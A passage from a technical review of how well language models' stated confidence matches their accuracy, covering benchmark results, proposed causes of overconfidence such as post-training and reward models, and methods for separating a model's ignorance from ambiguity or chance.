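These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. On LifeEval, a model can calculate a good confidence from what it knows about lifespans, so extra reasoning can help. When a question has no answer, a long chain of reasoning can still produce one, and the model may then trust that answer because it reached one. No study here tests this explanation directly by comparing the same model at several effort levels on both kinds of question.

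### How far the results generalise

Good calibration on one test doesn't reliably predict good calibration on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE of the 11 models on LifeEval, 0.025, but the second highest of the 15 on ConfidenceBench, 0.198. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, with an ECE of 0.086, but had an RMS calibration error of 0.51 on Humanity's Last Exam. These two measures differ, but because the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed 1, ECE must be at least the square of the RMS error. The model's ECE on the exam was therefore at least 0.26, about three times its ECE on ConfidenceBench.

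Small changes to the prompt can also affect calibration. Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence score on GSM8K, where it had been underconfident. It never gave the explanation, but its average confidence rose from 84% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9. The same request changed nothing for the other three models.

The direction of the errors is more consistent than their size. Models from several developers state too much confidence when questions are hard for them and too little when questions are easy, so the average overconfidence on any test depends on its mix of questions. On LifeEval, models were underconfident by 12 points with the 20-year margin and overconfident by 25 points with the one-year margin. An engineer therefore needs graded answers to the kind of question the model will be asked in use. Humanity's Last Exam, ConfidenceBench and LifeEval all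 use short answers with a definite grade, so they provide little evidence about long reports, conversations or multi-step tasks.

Little evidence has been published on the newest models, partly because developers' technical reports leave out calibration, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error. Rising accuracy will also make calibration error easier to misread. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 80% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions from the exam, and a model with that accuracy would have a calibration error of only 20 points even if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

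## Why stated confidence is often wrong

Most proposed explanations for these errors account for overconfidence but not underconfidence. The proposed causes are post-training, a bias towards the model's own answers, imitation of how people write about certainty, and a gap between what a model's activations encode and the number it writes. These causes can act together, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

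### Post-training

A base model, which has had no post-training, can be well calibrated when its confidence is measured by how much its sampled answers agree in meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When base models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, and the small ones did as well as the large ones.

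Nobody had trained the models to do this. Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the training objective, which is the log score applied to each next token. Suppose that on some questions a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The expected log score for the choice between that meaning and all others is 0.696. Lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning until they total 60% would improve the score to 0.673. Training should find an improvement like this if it is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind improves its score. They have only partly proved which adjustments are easy to learn and that training finds them.

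The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Vistula" answers less likely overall, it must estimate before it starts writing how likely it is to give one. That is feasible for a simple factual question, but not for a maths problem whose answer emerges only after many steps. As the theory predicts, base models became badly calibrated on maths when they reasoned before answering. They were underconfident, because the most common final answer was nearly always right but many samples ended with a different one.

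The argument no longer applies when training uses rewards instead of the log score. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral-7B model and a version trained on example answers, both of which had learned from the log score, were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between answers.

This all concerns the spread of a model's answers and gives no reason to expect its stated confidence to be well calibrated. When a base model writes "80%", the log score rewards it for predicting what the writer of such a text would have put. That writer's accuracy has little to do with the model's.

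Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how post-training affected six open models on MMLU's four-option questions. They ran each tuned model with a plain prompt and again with the chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's. Post-training raised the average ECE, calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens, by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy rose by about 5 points.

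They then asked for confidence in each of the four options separately. The table averages their ECE results over the six models.

| Source of confidence | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer token probability | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

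The ECE of the stated percentages is high partly because only one option in four is right, so a model that gave 100% to every option would have an ECE of 0.75. Post-training made all four sources worse. But the base models' stated percentages already had an ECE of 0.39, nearly two thirds of the figure after post-training, so post-training doesn't explain most of the error.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same proportions with a more ordinary test, in which each model rated only the answer it had chosen. Across 30 models and eight classification tasks, the ECE of stated confidence averaged 0.19 for base models and 0.29 for tuned ones.

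### Rewards for confident wording and for bare correctness

Developers often tune assistants with a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new responses. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models score a response higher just for stating more confidence. They made two copies of a response that differed only in stated confidence, which was between 7 and 10 in one and between 0 and 3 in the other. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher score, even when people had rejected the response.

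Leng and colleagues also tested the suspected cause by changing it. Ordinary training against a reward model made two small assistants less well calibrated. When the researchers first trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, the resulting assistants had a lower expected calibration error (ECE). This is stronger evidence about the cause than a comparison of base and tuned models, which differ in many other ways.

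The bias may be more against hedging than in favour of expressed certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. Human annotators also showed no preference for certainty, but they marked down hedging. An assistant trained on such judgements would learn to leave out expressions of doubt.

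Reasoning models usually get a different reward as well, worth 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* points out that this doesn't penalise guessing. It also rewards a model for giving the same guess every time. Suppose that a model faces many similar questions on which answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right the other 30%, and it can't tell the cases apart. If it gives A with probability p, its expected reward is:

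0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

As with absolute error, the best policy is an extreme one, so the model should give A every time. Its repeated answers will then all agree, even though A is right only 70% of the time.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a related result, that a model can maximise this reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response. They argue that the model then does the same on unfamiliar questions, even when its response is wrong. After they trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, its average confidence on problems from a mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its ECE due to overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present before this training.

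Rewarding a model only for correct answers explains overconfidence in its samples and token probabilities better than it explains overconfidence in its stated confidence. The reward does not depend on the stated number, so it does not directly push that number up.

### Confidence in its own answers

The chat format might raise a model's confidence in an answer by marking it as the model's own. To test this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave each model a question with an answer placed either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The average stated percentage was 18 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's reply. The difference was 16 points for P(True) and 27 for confidence expressed in phrases.

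They call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have the opposite effect and raise confidence in the user's answers. The bias varies a lot between models. When models stated their confidence as a percentage on MMLU, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B, 11 for GPT-5.2 and under 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model states more confidence in an answer attributed to it because it would have given a different one if it had been unsure. This is reasonable, since an option the model chose is more likely to be right than one picked at random. The inference fails in their MMLU test because the test attributes all four options to the model in turn, including those it would never have chosen. But the bias also appeared on open questions with no options, where stated confidence differed by an average of 8 to 17 percentage points, depending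 on the dataset.

Presenting answers as the model's own explains only part of its overconfidence. A model's confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. When the options were presented as the model's own, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the model was asked for its confidence. When they were presented as the user's, the average was still between 135% and 243%.

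An engineer can remove this part of the error without any training by copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking for the confidence there, which requires one extra call.

### Imitation and default numbers

Language models learn to express certainty from text written by people, who use some numbers far more than others. The survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a study that found this skew in the Pile, a large collection of training text. The survey concludes that the percentages a model states probably reflect its training text as well as its uncertainty.

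Dai and Wang's results are consistent with such a habit. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, on 42% of questions, and was right on 85% of those. The harm comes mainly from giving the same high number to questions of very different difficulty. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five changes a number by at most 2.5 points, which adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score.

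Unlike the other causes, a default number can also explain underconfidence. A model that always states 90% will be 40 points overconfident on a test where it gets half the answers right, and 8 points underconfident on one where it gets 98% right. Claude Haiku 3 came close to this on LifeEval.

The tone of a prompt can also change a model's stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question. Cues about attitude raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's token probabilities. In general, the two measures were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.135 across questions.

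*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) looks in the training data for signs that models imitate how people express confidence. For each answer, the researchers retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for confidence and the number given. They then estimated each document's influence by comparing gradients, which show how training on a text would change the model. For OLMo2-13B, the documents about the topic had more influence in 44% of the comparisons, so generic talk about confidence was usually more influential. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, the documents about the topic had more influence in 59% of the comparisons.

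These results are only weak evidence of imitation. Leaving the stated number out of the calculation hardly changed them. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that the measure barely depends on the stated number, which is what needs explaining.

Imitation of people also cannot explain why tuned models sound more certain than base models. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and that only models trained on human preferences did the reverse.

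### What the activations encode

A model's activations often contain better information about its chance of being right than the number it writes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compares the two in two reasoning models. The researchers fitted a linear probe at the last token before the answer, after the model had finished reasoning, using 10,000 graded questions from TriviaQA. They then tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, with ten answers to each question. The probe's ECE was between 5 and 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. For Qwen3-14B, the results were:

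| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on thousands of graded answers and the stated numbers were not adjusted using any. On TriviaQA, an engineer could have used the same answers to correct the stated numbers. The result on EntityQuestions is stronger evidence for the probe, which was not trained on that dataset, where the model's accuracy was 46 points lower. The probe also had a higher AUROC there, 0.91 against 0.81, and rescaling the stated numbers can't close that gap.

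Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found an extreme case in the small model Gemma 3 4B. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but got only 57% right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55. The spread of its first-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.70, and the best of six probes had one of 0.84.

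The probe's score is closer to P(IK), the chance that the model gets the question right, than to P(True), the chance that a particular answer is right. When *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compared only answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.65 for one model and 0.64 for the other. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as a majority vote. If a model answers "the Vistula" seven times and "the Oder" three times, the probe may correctly indicate that the model usually gets this question right, but it gives only weak guidance on which river is correct. It is therefore too simple to conclude that a model has the information to identify its wrong answers and fails to report it.

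### Why the information doesn't reach the number

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for signals of accuracy and stated confidence inside models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fitted a separate probe to predict each, then compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

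This is weaker evidence of separate signals than it seems, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Probes along perpendicular directions can also give correlated results if the activations along those directions vary together. Miao and Ungar also fitted the two probes on different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence.

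Their comparison of prompts suggests that stated confidence may be less reliable when a model solves a problem and rates its confidence in the same reply. They measured the similarity between the direction separating high from low confidence and the direction separating high from low accuracy. It reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model also solved the problem in the same reply. This is a reason to ask for confidence in a separate call, though a better test would be to check whether doing so makes the stated confidence more accurate.

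Miao and Ungar also showed that the confidence direction affects what the model writes. Adding it to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's average stated confidence on maths questions from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence to particular components of two 3-billion-parameter models. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced its answer with the true one, and recorded which components changed the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. A small set of components in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the effect. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference.

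To isolate the effect, however, they kept only the unusual cases in which inserting the true answer made the model less confident. In these cases the model may believe its wrong answer, and the components may carry that belief rather than a separate tendency to exaggerate. Replacing the output of the ten most important components with a fixed average cut one model's ECE from 0.57 to 0.02 on PopQA. But lowering every confidence score can also produce a low ECE on hard questions, so this result doesn't show that the new scores separated right answers from wrong ones any better.

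Stated confidence depends partly on the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence as it answers and stores it at the token just after the answer, before any request for a number. When they copied the activation at that token from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated number fell. The stored signal also predicted the stated number better than token probabilities alone did. They conclude that the model is evaluating its answer, not just reporting how fluently it wrote it.

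### A number that predicts commitment

A model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to commit to an answer more than the likelihood that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to commit to it or tell the user "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC higher by an average of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and reply format. For token probabilities in the four models that didn't reason first, the difference was 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

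A difference like this could arise trivially, for example if a model commits whenever its confidence is above 70%. Its confidence would then predict the decision perfectly, however badly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from token probabilities whatever they shared with stated confidence, the remainder still predicted correctness (AUROC 0.69).

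This shows that the stated number and the decision share an influence unrelated to whether the answer is right. That influence could be a readiness to commit, as Kumaran argues, or it could be the errors in a single noisy estimate of correctness that both depend on. The activations of Gemma 4 31B fit either explanation. A probe at the token after the answer, before the choice appeared in the model's input, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

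A stated confidence of 95% is a better sign that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is true. If a system asks a model for its confidence and then asks it whether to submit the answer, the two checks are therefore not independent.

### Evidence in favour of stated confidence

In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in the tuned models of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note this finding but got the opposite result, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.22 for token probabilities. However, they made models rate every option, including ones that the models hadn't chosen. Unlike the separately stated percentages, the token probabilities of the four options also had to add up to 100%. Their results therefore don't overturn the earlier finding for answers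 that a model has chosen freely.

Token probabilities are also a weaker alternative to stated confidence in models that reason before answering, because the reasoning has often settled the answer before the model writes it. In reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families the same 100 TriviaQA questions and corrected errors in the answer key. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for the other, while agreement with three more samples reached only 0.77 and 0.79. Agreement missed some errors because the samples unanimously supported six of the 17 wrong answers.

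The two models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are uncertain. One more confident wrong answer would have lowered the 0.96 to about 0.9. The questions were also easy for both models, and a high AUROC doesn't show that the stated confidence was calibrated. When Meyer and colleagues asked again about the same answers with equivalent prompts, the stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average.

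Underconfidence is also hard to explain if training only inflates stated confidence. OpenAI's o3, for example, was underconfident on GSM8K. This could come from a default number or from the choice of reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a range of rewards that cover both the answer and the stated confidence. Rewards at one end of the range made models relatively overconfident and those at the other end made them relatively underconfident, so the direction of the error depends partly on which reward developers choose.

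### Telling the causes apart

The proposed causes have different observable effects, so an engineer can test for each one. The tests for ownership, default numbers and commitment need only the model's text, while the others need a base model, a reward model, training checkpoints or access to activations.

| Possible cause | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training in general | The tuned model is less well calibrated than its base model | Give both versions the same questions, with and without the chat format |
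| A reward model that dislikes doubt | The assistant rarely hedges or states a low number | Attach high and low confidence to copies of one response and compare the rewards |
| Rewards for bare correctness | Repeated answers agree more often than they are right | Compare agreement with accuracy at several points in training, on new questions |
| Ownership bias | Confidence is higher when the answer appears as the model's own | Move the same answer into the user's message and ask again |
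| Default numbers | One or two round values make up most replies, on easy and hard questions alike | Find the most common value and measure accuracy at that value for each level of difficulty |
| Information that doesn't reach the number | A probe ranks answers better than stated confidence does | Recalibrate both on the same graded answers, then compare them on a different dataset |
| Commitment in place of correctness | The number predicts whether the model will submit an answer better than whether it is right | Ask for the decision in a separate call and compare the two AUROCs |

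## Separating what the model does not know from what cannot be known

Even a well-calibrated confidence doesn't show why a model is unsure, and the right response depends on the reason. Suppose an engineer asks a model each of the questions below many times, and its answers to each question split evenly between two options. If confidence is measured by agreement among the samples, it is 50% for every question.

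| Question | Why the answers split | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| In which decade did a small Estonian town's library open? | The model has learned too little | Look it up, or decline to answer |
| Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*? | The 1967 and 2016 films had different actors | Ask which film |
| Name an animal that lives in the desert | Both answers are right | Give either one |
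| Will this fair coin land heads? | Chance | State the odds |

The library question is a case of epistemic uncertainty. Most accounts class the other three as aleatoric, although each needs a different response. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the main practical distinction between ambiguity, which calls for a clarifying question, and ignorance of a fact, which calls for a search or for deferring to someone else. A model that mistakes ambiguity for ignorance will search and find good evidence for both voice actors, while a model that makes the opposite mistake will ask the user a question whose answer doesn't help.

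Moving the threshold on a single score can't fix this. In the tests in *Why Don't You Know?*, models showed low confidence on questions with several right answers. On vague questions, they almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their confidence appeared higher than when they were simply wrong. A threshold strict enough to catch the vague questions would therefore reject many correct answers to other questions.

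### Splitting the total among several models

The standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to ask several models. If model k gives probability pₖ to "yes", its entropy is H(pₖ) = −pₖ ln pₖ − (1 − pₖ) ln(1 − pₖ), and:

H(average of pₖ) = average of H(pₖ) + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty after pooling the models' probabilities. Disagreement is the mutual information between the answer and the model, which is how much knowing which model is answering helps predict the answer.

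| Probabilities from two models | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The pooled probability is 0.5 in both of the top rows, so a single confidence number would be the same for both. But two models that each give 0.5 agree that both outcomes are equally likely, while models that give 0.9 and 0.1 are fairly confident in opposite outcomes, and at least one has the odds wrong.

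The usual interpretation treats the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between models as epistemic uncertainty. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains why. If every model had learned the true probabilities, they would all agree, and any remaining entropy would come from the question itself. Models that have not learned them should err in different ways, and so disagree. That last step is an assumption, and it can fail even when the models report their uncertainty honestly. Two models with no information about the Estonian library may both give a probability of 0.5, and the formula then counts their shared ignorance as aleatoric uncertainty.

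Variance splits the same way, as it did for the two hospitals. For predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the total variance of the outcome is 0.25, of which 0.09 is the average variance within each model and 0.16 is the variance between them.

In theory, the set should contain every version of the model that its training data leave plausible. With small networks, researchers approximate this by training several copies from different random starting points, but that costs too much for a large language model. Hou and colleagues instead gave ChatGPT different worked examples in the prompt and treated each version as a separate model. This didn't work, because the average entropy was barely higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones.

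### Asking models from different developers

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used models that already exist. Their set has five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. They compare answers by similarity of meaning, where 1 means the same, and define:

Aleatoric = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

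Total = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

Epistemic = total − aleatoric

Suppose a model always answers "the Oder", one of four other models agrees with it, and the other three always answer "the Vistula". The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is 0, so sampling the first model repeatedly would not reveal a problem, but the total uncertainty is 0.75, all of it epistemic.

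These quantities only resemble the entropy decomposition, because the epistemic part can be negative and mutual information can't. If the model outputs "the Vistula" 60% of the time and "the Oder" 40%, while the other models always output "the Vistula", the aleatoric part is 0.48 and the total is 0.40, so the epistemic part is −0.08. The total measures how little the model's answers resemble those of the other models, and the model's own consistency affects it only through that resemblance.

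Disagreement between models is still a useful warning sign. Hamidieh and colleagues added it to a model's own inconsistency to get a total uncertainty. They compared this total, computed from two samples from each of five models, with the self-consistency of one model over ten samples. Averaged over the five models, the total had a higher AUROC on all ten tasks, with the largest gain, 0.15, on questions that require combining several documents. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the wrong ones had clearly higher disagreement with other models. But the gain can be small for a system that declines its least certain answers. After such a system rejected a fifth of the trivia answers, accuracy was 70.2% using the total and 69.0% using the model's own consistency.

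The epistemic score worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. It worked worst on summaries, because models can write different but equally good ones. These differences raise the score even when no model lacks knowledge, although the decomposition was supposed to separate missing knowledge from this kind of variation.

MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* reports that choosing models from different companies for the set worked better than the more complex approaches the team tried.

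### Errors that models share

Disagreement between models can't reveal an error that they all make. If two models both give 0.9 to a falsehood, the formula reports no disagreement and little uncertainty of any kind. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

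Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10% and the errors are independent, both models accept the same 1% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 raises this overlap to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured this with 15 open models on five datasets. When two models both accepted a claim in their written answers, the claim was false up to 37% of the time. Choosing models from different families helped little. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates matter as much as the correlation, so a more accurate second model may be a better choice than one that differs more from the first.

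*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a test of over 12,000 that all 37 models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options on each question, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. Instead, all 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated link between them. It also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so disagreement between models may become less informative as they improve.

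Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no answer key. It presents both models separately with "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so the check misses the error.

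### Clarifying the question before sampling

Hou and colleagues reversed the usual approach by keeping one model and varying the question. The model writes several clarifications of the question and then answers each clarified version. The entropy splits as before, but the parts swap meanings:

Total entropy = disagreement between versions + average entropy within a version

Disagreement now measures the question's ambiguity. Suppose a model answers "Sterling Holloway" when the snake question specifies the 1967 film and "Scarlett Johansson" when it specifies the 2016 film. With equal weight on each film, the total entropy is 0.693 and all of it comes from disagreement, so the model should ask which film the user means. If the model splits evenly between the two names whichever film the question specifies, the total is still 0.693, but none of it comes from disagreement. Asking the user wouldn't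 help, so the model needs to look up the cast.

The entropy that remains after clarification is a good estimate of the model's ignorance only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. Clarifying a question about a coin toss does not make the outcome predictable, so this method would count the toss's entropy as ignorance.

The result also depends on the clarifications. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, require that each one have exactly one right answer and that this answer also be right for the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" meets the first condition but not the second. Their method checks candidate answers in a loop:

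1. Ask the model several times to list all plausible answers.
2. For each answer, have it write a clarified question to which that answer would be right.
3. Ask the model each clarified question several times.
4. Keep the answer only if it is the most common reply and comes up often enough.

If several answers remain, the model should ask for clarification. If one remains, it can answer, and if none do, it should abstain. The method was the best at recovering the set of right answers in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. But it checks only for consistency, so it can accept a false answer that the model consistently supports.

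Tang and colleagues argue that ambiguity depends on the model as well as the question. A model that knows only the 2016 film has only one interpretation, so they treat the question as unambiguous for that model. This describes the model well, but a user who meant the 1967 film still gets the wrong name. Even the strongest model they tested knew far fewer valid answers than exist, so a low count of answers can mean either that the question is clear or that the model doesn't know the other answers.

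### Measuring sensitivity to the parameters

A gradient-based estimate needs neither extra models nor extra samples. It measures how much an answer's probability would change if the model's parameters were slightly different. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, start by approximating the probability as a straight-line function of the parameters θ near their trained values θ*:

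p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + g·(θ − θ*)

The gradient g gives the slope for each parameter. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameters, which describes how uncertain training has left them, the variance of the probability is:

Var(p) ≈ gᵀΣg

Nobody can compute Σ in full for a model with billions of parameters, and estimating it requires training data that developers rarely publish. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore assume that all parameters are equally uncertain and vary independently, so Σ is a constant σ² times the identity matrix. They set σ² to 1, which leaves two simple formulas:

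Epistemic = ‖g‖² (the sum of the squared slopes)

Aleatoric = p(1 − p)

For a longer answer, the method uses averages over the answer's tokens. It gets the epistemic estimate from one backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients during training. It ran 46 to 107 times faster than methods that need repeated samples.

On small problems where the true variance could be computed, its rank correlation with the epistemic estimate was between 0.44 and 0.99. Results for language models were mixed. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the two estimates combined had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.55 for P(True). On TriviaQA, the epistemic estimate had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while P(True) had 0.69.

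The formula suggests one reason for the weak result. For a choice between two options with a score difference z, the slope of p is p(1 − p) times the slope of z. The epistemic estimate therefore includes the square of the aleatoric estimate as a factor, which makes it about 640 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, other things being equal. A model that is confidently wrong will usually get a low epistemic score, although those errors are the most important to catch.

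Because σ² is unknown, the estimates cannot be compared between models, and the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty is arbitrary. Rankings within one model are unaffected. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the estimates from three models and tested it on a fourth, it did no better than chance.

### Treating logits as evidence

*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the amount of evidence from the model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into token probabilities. Asked to name a president, Llama 2 gave its most likely name a probability of only 0.377, because it knew many presidents. It gave a much higher probability to its answer about the future of the universe, for which it knew only one hypothesis. Ma and colleagues argue that large logits would show that the model has seen many examples, and that converting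 them to probabilities discards this information.

Their method uses a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution from two outcomes to any number, with the K largest logits in place of the hospitals' counts. With α₁ to α_K as those logits and α₀ as their sum:

Aleatoric = −Σ (αₖ/α₀)(ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1))

Epistemic = K / Σ(αₖ + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which approximates the natural logarithm for large values. The aleatoric formula gives the average entropy of distributions drawn from the Dirichlet, and the epistemic formula falls as the total evidence grows. A high aleatoric and low epistemic score should therefore indicate strong evidence for several good answers, while two high scores should indicate too little evidence to answer. Ma and colleagues define each token's reliability as 1/(aleatoric × epistemic) and average it over the least reliable tokens in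 an answer.

Logits differ from counts in one crucial way. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the conversion depends only on the differences between logits. Ma and colleagues raise this problem themselves, with the logits 20 and 18 and the logits 30 and 28. Applying their formulas to both pairs gives:

| | 20 and 18 | 30 and 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
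| Dirichlet's mean probabilities | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| Aleatoric | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Epistemic | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Reliability | 29 | 44 |

The model behaves identically in both columns, yet its reliability rises by half. The Dirichlet also treats the two tokens as nearly equal, although the model gives one of them a much higher probability.

Ordinary training does little to determine the absolute size of the logits. The gradient of the log score for each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if it was the correct token. These gradients add up to zero, so training never directly pushes all the logits up or down together. Their common level comes from the starting weights, any penalty on large weights, and side effects of learning which tokens to prefer. In a standard model, an engineer could add the same vector to every token's output weights. This would shift all the logits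 at a given position equally, by an amount that varies between positions. The "evidence" would change everywhere, but the model's token probabilities would stay the same.

Ma and colleagues reply that training does constrain the logits. They rewrite the log score as the loss used in evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output amounts of evidence, plus terms that they interpret as a penalty on large logits. But the parts that depend on the logits' common level cancel when the loss and these terms are added. In evidential deep learning, the developer chooses a loss that depends on the total evidence, so the total has a meaning that an ordinary language model's logits lack.

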